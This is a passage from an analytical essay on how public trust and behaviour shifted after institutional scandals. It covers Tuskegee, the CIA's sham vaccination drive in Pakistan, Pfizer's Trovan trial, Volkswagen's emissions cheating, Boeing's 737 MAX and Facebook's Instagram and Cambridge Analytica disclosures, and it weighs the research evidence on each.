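Health researchers raised other doubts early on. The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men’s health*, a commentary on the 2016 working paper, points out that the data on mistrust came only from 1998, so they cannot show that mistrust rose in 1972. A second commentary on the same site, *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?*, notes that a circle around Tuskegee almost exactly covers the Deep South, where black patients might have received worse care for many reasons. It also expresses doubt that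 black men would have kept their fears from black women.

The method removes any constant difference between regions, which weakens the objection about the Deep South. For the objection to hold, something would have had to change around 1972 for older black men in particular. A general worsening of care for black patients in the South should have harmed women too, so the lack of an effect on women counts against that explanation, although mistrust doesn't easily explain it either.

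The economist Robert Kaestner raised a more serious challenge in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024), published in Econ Journal Watch. He re-examined the data and concluded that they provide no credible evidence that the disclosure raised black men's mortality. He objected to the theoretical assumptions and statistical methods in Alsan and Wanamaker's work, though he accepts that the scandal could plausibly have created mistrust. The estimate of lost years of life is the least secure part of this research, although it is the part most often repeated.

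### The CIA's false vaccination campaign

In July 2011 people in Pakistan learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban, who had been telling parents since the early 2000s not to trust vaccines, could now point to a real plot in which Pakistani doctors had taken part.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) uses a national household survey to compare children born before and after the disclosure. Because the researchers had no direct record of which parents had heard or believed the Taliban's message, they measured exposure by each district's support for Islamist parties. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they explain their assumption that parents in districts with more support would be more likely to change their minds about vaccines.

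Vaccination rates fell by between 23% and 39% in a district at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to one at the 10th percentile. These are percentages of the original rate, so if 60% of children would otherwise have received a vaccine, a 23% fall would leave about 46%, and a 39% fall about 37%.

The estimate compares districts, so it excludes any loss of confidence that parents across Pakistan shared, and the national effect could be larger. But the estimate would be too high if something else reduced vaccination in strongly Islamist districts after 2011. For example, vaccinators may have stopped visiting places where the Taliban were campaigning against them.

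Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the vaccination rate fell further for girls than for boys. A shortage of vaccinators would probably have affected both about equally, so the difference suggests that parents' decisions caused at least part of the fall.

### Pfizer's drug trial in Nigeria

In 1996, during a severe meningitis epidemic, the American drug company Pfizer tested Trovan, a new antibiotic, on children at a hospital in Kano, a mostly Muslim state in northern Nigeria. Its staff worked beside the charity Doctors Without Borders, which was treating patients with an established antibiotic. Pfizer gave 100 children Trovan and 100 others a standard drug, allegedly at a third of the recommended dose. Eleven children died, and parents reported that others had become disabled. Many parents later said that nobody had told them it was an experiment. One father said the family had been desperate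 for drugs and had accepted them in good faith (Taipei Times, 2007).

The Washington Post exposed the trial in December 2000. In the working paper *'We Are Not Guinea Pigs'*, Archibong and Annan (2023) estimated how the exposé affected routine childhood vaccination. They compared the children of Muslim and non-Muslim mothers, because the victims were Muslim and Muslim religious leaders led the protests that followed. The table shows the percentage-point change for Muslim mothers relative to non-Muslim mothers.

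| Vaccine | All | Mothers with schooling | Mothers without schooling | Muslim-minority districts | Muslim-majority districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | −6.7 | −6.0 | −4.1 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | −5.9 | −7.2 | −2.5 | −7.9 | +0.1 |
| Polio | −4.0 | −5.9 | −1.1 | −5.9 | −1.4 |
| Measles | −5.3 | −7.1 | −2.5 | −7.3 | −1.1 |

The falls in the first column are between 8% and 17% relative to how many Muslim mothers had vaccinated their children before. Archibong and Annan report negative effects for up to 12 years after the exposé.

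Archibong and Annan conclude that educated mothers reacted more strongly because they were more likely to have read the news, and that Muslims in mainly non-Muslim districts reacted more strongly because they relied more on their religious leaders. Neither pattern is well established. The estimates for mothers without schooling are imprecise, and the gaps between them and educated mothers could easily be due to chance. Archibong and Annan describe the difference between Muslim-minority and Muslim-majority districts as statistically significant, but a simple calculation from their standard errors does not support this for any of the four vaccines.

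The results for Muslim-majority districts need care because the method removes any change that a whole state shares in a given year. In Kano, where about 99% of people are Muslim, that is nearly the entire effect, so an estimate close to zero there may mean only that there were too few non-Muslim families to compare with. Parents in the Muslim north plainly did react, since religious leaders in five northern states organised a boycott of polio vaccination in 2003 that lasted over a year.

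The surveys also lack data on children born between 1991 and 1997, and the researchers excluded those born between the trial and the exposé because rumours might already have reached their parents. The "before" group was therefore born by 1990 and the "after" group from 2001 onward. Much else could have changed for Muslim families in that decade. The timing still supports the exposé as the cause, because vaccination among Muslim children dropped sharply right after it and was lowest for those born in 2001 (2002 for polio).

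### Why people avoided institutions that had done nothing wrong

International health bodies, including the World Health Organization, ran the polio campaign that northern Nigerians boycotted. The campaign had no part in Pfizer's trial of Trovan, which wasn't a vaccine. Yet people who supported the boycott cited the trial when interviewers asked for their reasons. One said, "We cannot trust the white man or our federal government," grouping the company with the foreign health agencies and the government.

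The victims in these scandals also belonged to a group that others could recognise as their own. A patient who gets a headache from AescuMed's pill learns something about the pill, but black men learned from the Tuskegee study how officials were willing to treat black men, which was relevant to any clinic they might visit. Alsan, Wanamaker and Hardeman, in *The Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, use the term "peripheral trauma" for harm to members of a group who were not its targets.

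It also mattered that the conduct was deliberate, because later good behaviour does little to disprove bad intentions. One rumour behind the Nigerian boycott, for example, was that the vaccine would make girls infertile years later. A nurse could not disprove that by vaccinating a thousand children safely.

People could also act on their distrust by not seeking care. Missing a check-up or a vaccination does little immediate harm, though it may do harm later. Slovic argued that staying away also sustains distrust, because people who avoid doctors never find out whether they were wrong about them.

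Influential groups kept the stories circulating. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann argue that events that cast doubt on vaccines do more damage when organised groups want to spread mistrust. The Nigerian boycott ended only after federal officials worked with the local religious leaders who had spread the suspicion to demonstrate that the vaccine was safe. The Taipei Times reports that polio eventually spread from Nigeria to 25 countries that had been free of it, and that people have cited the Pfizer affair as one reason for suspicion of Western medicine.

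The distrust did not extend to all of medicine. Archibong and Annan found no change in Muslim mothers' use of nurses, midwives or traditional birth attendants during pregnancy. Their use of doctors fell by 5 points, which the researchers attribute to doctors leaving the north. Mothers may find it easier to trust a midwife they know and whose help they want than a stranger who arrives to vaccinate a healthy child.

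Most corporate scandals lack several of these conditions. Drivers who learn that a carmaker cheated have little in common except the car, and few of them think the company set out to harm people like them. They can also switch to another make, so the scandal may help rival carmakers as well as damage them. A parent who distrusts vaccinators usually has no other service to turn to, so losing trust means going without vaccines. But the conditions depend more on what happened than on the kind of organisation. For example, Pfizer's trial had effects much like those of a government scandal, even though Pfizer is a company.

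### Harm and concealment in the same news

Like the experiments on corporate crises, these studies cannot separate people's reaction to the harm from their reaction to the secrecy. That would require a similar case in which the institution disclosed its own conduct. If the Public Health Service had announced in 1950 that it was leaving men untreated, black men might have been just as unwilling to see a doctor.

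In Nigeria, the harm itself is disputed. Five children given Trovan died, as did six given the low dose of the standard drug. About 11% of recorded patients died across the whole epidemic. Pfizer said that meningitis had killed the children, while an expert panel hired by the Nigerian government found the company at fault. The similar numbers of deaths do not prove that Pfizer was blameless, since the low dose may have been dangerous too. But they suggest that the missing consent was a large part of why the story was so damaging.

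The CIA's campaign seems closer to a pure case of deception, because the scandal concerned its hidden purpose, not vaccine injuries. But the whole operation was a deception, so the agency had no separate danger to disclose. The candid vaccine messages that researchers have tested are very different, since they describe the drawbacks of a product the speaker sincerely recommends.

Much of the harm in these cases fell on people outside the organisation that kept the secret, so it would not count towards *C* in the earlier rule for when candour benefits an organisation. Archibong and Annan estimate that treating the extra illness among unvaccinated Muslim children could have cost about $81 million, compared with a reported settlement of $75 million between Pfizer and Kano state. Their estimate excludes deaths and assumes that a quarter of unvaccinated children fell ill. If a tenth did, the cost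 would be about $32 million.

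## Volkswagen and Boeing: investors, buyers and passengers

Car buyers and air passengers usually have more alternatives than the parents who stopped trusting vaccinators. Volkswagen and Boeing both hid flaws in their products from regulators and customers, and there are good records of how investors and buyers responded once the flaws became public.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

From 2009, Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that detected when a car was on a test stand. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but weakened them or switched them off on the road. The cars then emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air. Volkswagen deceived the regulators who approved the cars, the drivers who bought them as clean diesels, and the governments that gave those drivers tax credits.

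Researchers at West Virginia University noticed in May 2014 that Volkswagen's diesels polluted far more on the road than in official tests. US regulators ran their own tests and threatened not to approve the next year's models. Under this pressure, Volkswagen admitted to them on 3 September 2015 that it had used a defeat device, but it did not tell the public. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the public on 18 September, and Volkswagen apologised two days later.

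### What investors and new-car buyers did

In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) treat Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a natural experiment because it took the public by surprise. They report that the company's US-traded shares fell 33% in two trading days and were still 24% below their earlier price at the end of August 2016. Bloomberg (2017) reported that the shares had climbed back above their pre-scandal level, but German shares overall had risen by about a third since the scandal. In March 2021 Volkswagen again became Germany's most valuable listed company. Strobl (2021) attributes this to investors' growing confidence in its electric cars, so it tells us little about whether anyone trusted the company's emissions figures.

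Much of the early loss in Volkswagen's share value probably reflected what investors expected the company to pay out over the scandal. By 2 October 2015 shareholders had lost nearly $45 billion, or about €40 billion. By the end of 2018 Volkswagen had set aside €29 billion for the scandal. If investors had foreseen that whole sum, it would explain over 70% of their loss and leave about €11 billion for lost sales, damaged reputation and everything else. This split is very rough because investors could only guess at the sum in 2015.

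The Volkswagen group, which includes Audi, Porsche and several other brands, sold a record 10.3 million vehicles in 2016, 3.8% more than the year before. The growth came from China, where Volkswagen sells almost no diesels (Fortune, 2017), so the worldwide total doesn't show that customers hardly cared. Chinese sales rose 12.2% to almost four million, according to Euronews' *Toyota loses out to Volkswagen as world's top carmaker* (2017). That is a gain of about 430,000 vehicles, while the group's total rose by only about 380,000, so sales in the rest of the world must have fallen slightly.

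The Volkswagen group's sales in Europe rose 4% in 2016, less than the market as a whole (Best Selling Cars Blog, *World Full Year 2016*, 2017). The Volkswagen brand lost market share there (AJOT, *VW Takes Global Sales Crown From Toyota Amid Diesel Crisis*). Group sales reached another record of 10.7 million in 2017, but growth in Western Europe was again sluggish, according to DW's *Volkswagen sales climb despite Dieselgate* (2018).

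In the United States, Volkswagen's reputation fell much further than its sales. The company came last of 100 well-known companies in the Harris Poll's reputation survey for 2016, but the Volkswagen brand's US sales fell by only about 8% that year. Some of that drop came from the company's decision to stop selling diesels there, which had made up roughly a fifth of the brand's sales, rather than from lost trust. Discounts may also have kept some customers who had doubts about the company.

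### Used diesels in three countries

Used-car prices measure buyers' reactions more directly, because the manufacturer doesn't set them. The table shows the results for the affected diesels.

| Country | What researchers or dealers measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Asking prices, two to seven months later | €258 to €611 lower, roughly 2% to 4% |
| Israel | Asking prices over the following year | 6% lower |
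| United States | Auction prices soon after the announcement | 16% lower, compared with 6% for all used cars |

The German figures come from *Sorting on the Used-Car Market After the Volkswagen Emission Scandal* (Strittmatter and Lechner, 2019), which analysed 1.1 million cars listed on a large advertising website. It compared changes in the asking prices of Volkswagen diesels with those of other makers' diesels of similar age, mileage and specification. Prices fell only for Volkswagen diesels that met the Euro 5 emission standard, the group that contained the defeat devices. There was no significant effect for all Volkswagen diesels combined.

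A check within the same study makes the German result less convincing. Volkswagen diesels that met the newer Euro 6 standard did not have the device, so their prices should have changed little. Instead, their estimated asking prices rose by €478 to €2,653, often by more than the Euro 5 prices fell. Strittmatter and Lechner suggest that dealers may have raised these prices to make the Euro 5 cars look more attractive. The method may also have missed another change in the market.

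Ater and Yoseph (2022), in *The Impact of Environmental Fraud on the Used Car Market*, found that sales of affected cars in Israel fell by 18% relative to other makers' diesels, and their prices fell by 6%. The number of affected cars sold each month rose slightly, from 230 to 243, while sales of the other diesels rose by about a third. The effect lasted for the whole year they studied.

The relative fall was concentrated among private sellers, while sales by companies and dealers hardly changed. One explanation is adverse selection. Buyers fear that people are selling their worst cars, so they offer less, and owners who know their car is fine keep it. A dealer can calm those fears by offering a warranty. In Germany, dealers rather than private sellers accounted for the increase in Volkswagen diesels on offer, although mostly those who offered no warranty.

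Buyers seem to have lost more confidence in the faulty cars than in Volkswagen itself. In the United States, used petrol Volkswagens lost 4.4% of their value while used cars in general lost 6%, according to Kelley Blue Book figures reported in Fleet Management Weekly. The larger fall for American diesels may reflect worries about repairs. By November 2015, Volkswagen had announced a fix for cars built to European standards, which Israel also uses, but American owners had to wait until 2017.

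### The damage to BMW and Mercedes-Benz

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that other German carmakers lost more customers because of the scandal than they gained from Volkswagen, because Americans came to think less of German cars in general. German carmakers had encouraged people to think of them as a group. Volkswagen claimed in a 2014 advertisement that everyone knew the best cars came from Germany.

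The researchers first compared monthly US sales using a difference-in-differences method. After the scandal, sales growth at BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to non-German makers. It still fell by 8.4 points when they excluded diesels, so a general dislike of diesel engines can't explain the result.

This comparison mixes two opposing effects. The scandal damaged BMW's reputation, but people who give up on Volkswagen may well buy a BMW, which hides some of that damage. To separate the two effects, Bachmann and colleagues built a model in which each household buys the car it values most, based on price, size, power and fuel economy. Surveys had asked buyers which car they bought and which other car they had most seriously considered, so the researchers could estimate which cars Volkswagen's customers would buy instead.

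The model let the value that households placed on three things change after the scandal: Volkswagen group cars, other German cars and diesel engines. It measures value in abstract units. The value of other German cars fell by 0.327 units, and a price rise of $10,000 lowers a car's value by an average of 1.59 units. The fall was therefore equivalent to a price rise of

$10,000 × 0.327 / 1.59 ≈ $2,057

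The same calculation gives $3,057 for Volkswagen's own cars, so makers not involved in the scandal suffered about two-thirds as much damage per car.

Finally, the researchers simulated the 2014 car market with each effect switched on or off.

| Effect on US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart | Change |
|---|---|
| Lower opinion of German cars (spillover) | −34.6% |
| Customers leaving Volkswagen | +11.0% |
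| Changed opinion of diesels | +0.2% |
| All three together | −23.5% |

The 34.6% figure in the paper's summary is an estimate of what would have happened if no Volkswagen customers had switched to the other German makers. The estimated loss of sales is 23.5%, or about 166,000 cars. Even this lower figure is hard to reconcile with the first comparison, which showed a relative fall in growth of only 9.2 points.

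The estimates changed considerably between drafts. In a 2019 version, Bachmann and colleagues estimated the spillover at about 472,000 cars worth $26.5 billion and the net loss at about 105,000 cars. In the later version, the spillover was roughly half as large, at about 245,000 cars worth $11.2 billion, but the net loss was larger. They also found in the 2019 version that buyers had turned against diesels, but did not find this in the later one. The $2,057 estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from a loss of about $4,200 to a gain of about $100, even ignoring uncertainty about how buyers respond to price. It is fairly likely that the scandal hurt other German makers, but the amount is very uncertain.

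Bachmann and colleagues argue that people did not suspect BMW or Mercedes-Benz of cheating too. Negative Twitter posts about Volkswagen rose sharply, while posts about the other two became less positive but no more negative, and Google searches for them did not increase. The one BMW in the West Virginia tests had passed. But it would have been reasonable to suspect Mercedes-Benz. In 2020 its parent company, Daimler, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle US claims that it had used defeat devices, without admitting that it had used them.

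### What Boeing left out about the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had new flight-control software called MCAS. It pushed the nose down automatically if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the manuals that pilots at most airlines used did not explain it.

According to the account Boeing accepted in its 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, two of its technical pilots learned in 2016 that MCAS could also operate at low speeds, not only in the rare high-speed manoeuvres they had described to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They did not tell the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed, and the group removed MCAS from its report. Other Boeing staff had told a different part of the FAA about the change. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because airlines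 wanted pilots of older 737s to switch without simulator training. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots, the only person prosecutors had charged.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered the MCAS software. Boeing described the software to airlines within two weeks, and pilots complained publicly that nobody had told them about it. In late November Boeing assured the public that the MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later accused Boeing of saying this while knowing that MCAS was an ongoing safety issue. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

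Investors seem to have accepted the reassurance. Boeing's shares reached a record high on 1 March 2019, more than three months after the omission became public. Nine days later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model.

### Investors and airlines

Boeing's shares fell 11% in the two trading days after the second crash. By the end of 2019 they were 23% below their pre-crash level, a loss of roughly $55 billion in market value, although the US market had risen by about 18%. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at over $18 billion, including compensation to airlines and the expense of building aircraft more slowly. The rest of the loss reflects lawsuits, delayed sales and the risk of a longer grounding, as well as any loss of trust. Share prices after early 2020 don't help separate these causes,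 because the pandemic stopped most air travel.

Orders are just as hard to interpret. Boeing delivered 380 aircraft in 2019, down from 806 in 2018, mainly because regulators had grounded the MAX. Customers cancelled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, but airlines needed fewer aircraft during the pandemic, and contracts typically let them cancel without penalty when a delivery was more than a year late.

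Some airlines committed to the MAX while it was still grounded. In June 2019 IAG, the owner of British Airways, signed a letter of intent for 200 of them. Ryanair ordered another 75 in December 2020, shortly after the FAA had cleared the aircraft to fly. These airlines may have got large discounts. They also had little choice, since Airbus is the only other major maker of comparable jets and had years of orders to fill. An airline with hundreds of 737s would also have to retrain its pilots and mechanics to switch to Airbus.

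### What passengers said and what they booked

Barclays surveyed about 1,800 air travellers in North America and Europe in spring 2019. About 44% said they would wait at least a year after the MAX returned to service before flying on it, and 52% would choose another aircraft if they could. The New York Times reported in December 2019 that Boeing's own research had found 40% of regular flyers unwilling to fly on the MAX.

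There is little good data on who avoided the MAX. It returned to US passenger service in December 2020, when the pandemic had cut air travel by more than half, so empty seats may have had nothing to do with the aircraft. There is better evidence for the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. One crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people, and the FAA grounded the type for over a month. Arnold Barnett and a colleague found in 1983 that passengers showed little sign of avoiding the DC-10 after it returned to service.

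After another DC-10 crashed in Iowa in 1989, Barnett and two other colleagues studied bookings. At first, roughly a third of the passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided it, but within a couple of months the share had fallen to about a tenth. A survey taken in the week after a crash might therefore be fairly accurate about that week but a poor guide to the following year.

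Pollsters name the MAX when they ask people whether they would fly on it, but ticket buyers mostly see prices and departure times. Suppose 40% of passengers say they would avoid the MAX, a quarter of them check the aircraft type before booking, and half of those find another flight that suits them. Only 5% of all passengers would then avoid it. The other 35% who said they would avoid it might fly on it and still distrust Boeing.

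### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair rivets and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing could not find a record of the work. Its chief executive acknowledged the company's mistake within days.

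Boeing's shares fell about 8% on the first trading day after the 2024 MAX 9 accident, compared with about 7% on the day of the 2018 Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people. That fits the theory that past crises make a new one more damaging, but it isn't a clean test, because many people initially suspected the airline in 2018, while in 2024 the fault clearly lay with Boeing or a supplier. Investors also had to consider what regulators would do. The first day's fall cost shareholders about $12 billion, while Boeing's compensation to airlines for the brief grounding of the MAX 9 came to $443 million in the first quarter. The FAA soon stopped Boeing from increasing production, which mattered much more to its profits than the compensation did.

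Passengers reacted too, but apparently not for long. The travel website Kayak reported that use of its filter to exclude the MAX had risen fifteenfold. If one search in 1,000 had used the filter before, the increase would bring that to only 1.5% of searches. Alaska Airlines told investors in April that some customers had booked with other airlines after the accident, but that its results for both February and March had beaten its expectations from before the grounding.

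Boeing's history mattered most in its dealings with prosecutors. Under the 2021 settlement, Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. In return, prosecutors would drop a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA if the company complied with the agreement for three years. The door plug blew out two days before that period ended. In May 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal in December. In 2025 the government agreed not to prosecute in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the case that November, although he said he did not think the dismissal was in the public interest.

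Airlines kept buying Boeing's planes. According to figures Boeing published in January 2026, it delivered 600 aircraft in 2025, its most since 2018, and won more net orders than Airbus for the first time since that year. Some of those orders accompanied trade negotiations with the US government, and Airbus still had a long waiting list, so the orders are not clear evidence that airlines trusted Boeing.

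The FAA's behaviour is a more direct measure of trust. Before the crashes, it let Boeing employees give each new 737 its final safety approval. In November 2019 it took over that job for the MAX, and government inspectors checked every aircraft before delivery. Nearly six years later, in September 2025, it began letting Boeing approve some of them again, in alternate weeks with the FAA.

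## Technology platforms after leaked internal research

An airline that gives up on Boeing may wait years for other aircraft, but someone who distrusts Facebook can close an account in a few minutes at no charge. In 2018 and again in 2021, journalists revealed things that Facebook had known about its own products and had not told its users. Few people said they trusted the company after either scandal, yet two years after each one, more people used Facebook every day than before it. (The company, which also owns Instagram and WhatsApp, renamed itself Meta in October 2021.)

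### What the Instagram studies found

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to The Wall Street Journal. On 14 September 2021 the newspaper reported on the company's research into teenagers and Instagram. In one study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. According to another slide, described in Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health*, one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Among teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts, 13% of the British and 6% of the Americans traced those thoughts to Instagram.

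These figures record how teenagers believed Instagram affected them, which may differ from its actual effects. Facebook wrote in its notes on *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* that the method could not support claims about cause. The samples were also small. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the best-known figure on body image came from 150 respondents, which gives a sampling error of about 7 percentage points either way. The psychologist Candice Odgers described the large peer-reviewed studies of young people's media use as "mostly null".

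Facebook also argued that the newspaper had ignored the positive findings. According to a company statement quoted in PhoneArena's *Facebook fires back after statistics show Instagram is toxic to teens*, girls who struggled with loneliness, anxiety or most of the other problems on the slide were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. This held for 11 of the 12 problems, all except body image. The company added that only about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram.

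That is a fair correction to some of the headlines, but the concern remains because a product can help most of its users and seriously harm a few. If the surveys are too weak to show that Instagram caused harm, they are also too weak to show that it helped.

### How Facebook had described the risk

In March 2021, when a congressional committee asked about children and mental health, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said research showed social apps could have benefits. Two months later Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported both remarks and concluded that Facebook had consistently played down the harm. It also found that the company had not shared its research with academics or lawmakers who asked for it.

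Both remarks may have been accurate about the average teenager. Mosseri later told The Wall Street Journal that some of the problems might not be widespread but could have a huge impact on people. If he already believed this in May, "quite small" was true but left out what parents most needed to know, which was how serious the harm could be. It would resemble the misleading truths that people in the negotiation experiments judged almost as harshly as lies.

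The choice of statistic can have the same effect. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineer, testified in 2026 that young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company publicly acknowledged, according to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). If one post in 2,000 on a hypothetical platform is harmful and each teenager sees 1,400 posts a week, the company could truthfully report that 0.05% of views are of harmful posts, even though about half of its teenage users see at least one in a given week.

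Once the leak was public, Facebook gave the two main slide decks to Congress and published them with its notes. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) presented the release as correcting a mischaracterisation. Because the leak came first, the company could not show that it would have published the decks unprompted.

### Trust, users and revenue after 2021

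Most polls from late 2021 have no matching poll from before the leak, so they can't show how much the leak changed trust. In one such poll, conducted by the Washington Post and the Schar School in November 2021, 72% of American adults said they trusted Facebook "not much" or "not at all" to handle their personal information and internet data responsibly. That question was also about privacy, not Facebook's effects on teenagers.

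Gallup asks Americans the same question every summer about their confidence in "large technology companies" as a group. The share with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence fell from 29% in 2021 to 26% in 2022. Average confidence in the institutions that Gallup tracks every year fell more, from 33% to 27%, so there is no sign that technology companies were hit especially hard. However, a fall in trust in Facebook alone might not show up in this figure.

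The table shows the company's results in the quarter of the leak and over the next two years.

| July to September | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users of Facebook | 1.93 billion | 1.98 billion | 2.09 billion |
| Daily users of any Meta app | 2.81 billion | 2.93 billion | 3.14 billion |
| Advertising revenue | $28.3 billion | $27.2 billion | $33.6 billion |
| Share price at the end of September | $339 | $136 | $300 |

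Facebook's share price was about $377 the day before the Instagram article and fell 10% over the rest of that month, while the Nasdaq index fell about 4%. The larger fall could instead reflect Facebook's announcement to advertisers on 22 September that Apple's new privacy rules were making their advertisements look less effective than they were.

The collapse in Meta's share price in 2022 had more to do with its business than with Haugen's leak. That February, Meta reported the first quarterly fall in Facebook's daily users and estimated that Apple's privacy rules would cost it about $10 billion that year. Investors also worried about competition from TikTok and Meta's heavy spending on virtual reality. The shares passed their old record in January 2024.

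Worldwide totals could hide a loss of American teenagers, the people the research was about, but Pew Research Center surveys show no large drop in their use of Instagram. The share who used it was 62% in 2022, 59% in 2023 and 61% in 2024.

### Cambridge Analytica

The 2018 scandal began with a personality quiz app that collected data on the people who took the quiz and on their Facebook friends, as many as 87 million profiles in all. The data reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but did not tell the people affected. The Observer and the New York Times revealed the scale of the transfer in March 2018.

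In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Facebook of telling investors that user data might be misused when the company had known for more than two years that misuse had already happened. Facebook paid $100 million to settle, without admitting or denying the charge.

Trust in Facebook fell sharply by one measure. The Ponemon Institute, a privacy research firm, asked Facebook users whether they agreed that the company was committed to protecting the privacy of their personal information. In 2017, 79% agreed. After Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018, 28% agreed. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in March 2018 found that 41% of Americans trusted Facebook to obey privacy laws, compared with 66% for Amazon.

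About 9% of the users in the Ponemon survey said they had already stopped using Facebook, but other surveys do not show a lasting loss of that size among American users after the scandal. Pew found that 68% of American adults used Facebook in January 2018 and 69% did a year later. Edison Research, which includes teenagers from the age of 12, recorded a fall from 67% in early 2017 to 62% in early 2018, before the scandal, and a figure of 61% in early 2019.

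People changed their use in smaller ways. In a Pew survey from mid-2018, 42% of adult Facebook users said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26% had deleted the app from their phone. Some of them probably did so before March, and deleting the app does not delete the account. Joanne Hinds and colleagues interviewed 30 users after the scandal and found that few had deleted their accounts or changed their privacy settings. Many thought that other people might fall for targeted political advertising but that they themselves would not.

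Facebook's shares fell 18% in the ten days after the story broke and recovered within two months. Its advertising revenue rose from $40 billion in 2017 to $55 billion in 2018 and $70 billion in 2019.

### Why people stay with a company they distrust

A social network is useful because other people are on it, so leaving alone means losing touch with them. In a 2023 study of more than 1,000 American college students, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted an average of $47 to give up Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. But they would have paid an average of $10 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to give it up together, and many who used Instagram would have preferred that it not exist.

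Habit also keeps people on these platforms. In late 2018, a few months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of users to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The median user had asked for about $100 to do it. Once free to return, the paid group spent over 20% less time on Facebook than the comparison group. Some of their earlier use had evidently been routine rather than a considered choice, and a news story disrupts a routine much less than four weeks off the platform does.

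The harm also fell on a minority. If Instagram seriously harmed 5% of its users and a quarter of those left, it would lose 1.25%, less than Facebook gained in the year after the leak. The other 95% could fully believe the reporting and still have no reason to leave based on their own experience.

Much of the public already distrusted Facebook by 2021. People who expect a company to hide things learn little about its character when they find out that it did. By contrast, confession seems to help companies with poor records because people don't expect it from them.

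Advertisers, not users, pay Facebook, and they mostly care how many people see their ads. A loss of trust would probably reduce use more for a product that people pay for and can replace without others having to switch too, such as a headache pill.

### Claims, settlements and verdicts

Prosecutors and private lawyers later obtained far more of Meta's internal documents than Haugen had copied. In November 2025 a court unsealed a filing by American school districts about a 2020 study called Project Mercury. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and Meta then cancelled further work and did not disclose the result. Meta's spokesman said the company stopped the research because the method was flawed.

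The alleged result is plausible, since Allcott's experiment also found that leaving Facebook slightly improved people's well-being. The objection to it also has some basis, because participants in such a study know they have stopped using Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. A company that had this concern could have published the study and explained its doubts.

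In 2026 several cases against Meta reached juries or settlements.

| Case | What a court found | What Meta must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman, Los Angeles, March | Jury: negligent design and failure to warn | 70% of $6 million |
| New Mexico, young people's safety, March | Jury: Meta misled users | $375 million, plus $567 million ordered later |
| 51 attorneys general, August | None; Meta settled and denied the claims | Up to $17 billion over ten years |
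| New Mexico, privacy, October | Jury: 26 of 29 statements were misleading | $25 billion |

The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube knew of possible harm to minors and did not adequately warn them, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The jury did not find that social media was the only cause of the woman's illness. Her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor", as Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains. The jurors were not unanimous, and Meta has appealed, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

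The August settlement left no verdict on the states' main accusation, that Meta hid what it knew. The settlement's size is uncertain. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta will pay about 30% of the $17 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures and match the sum. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) puts Meta's settlements with the states at up to $18 billion. The full $17 billion, spread over ten years, equals about three days of Meta's 2025 revenue each year.

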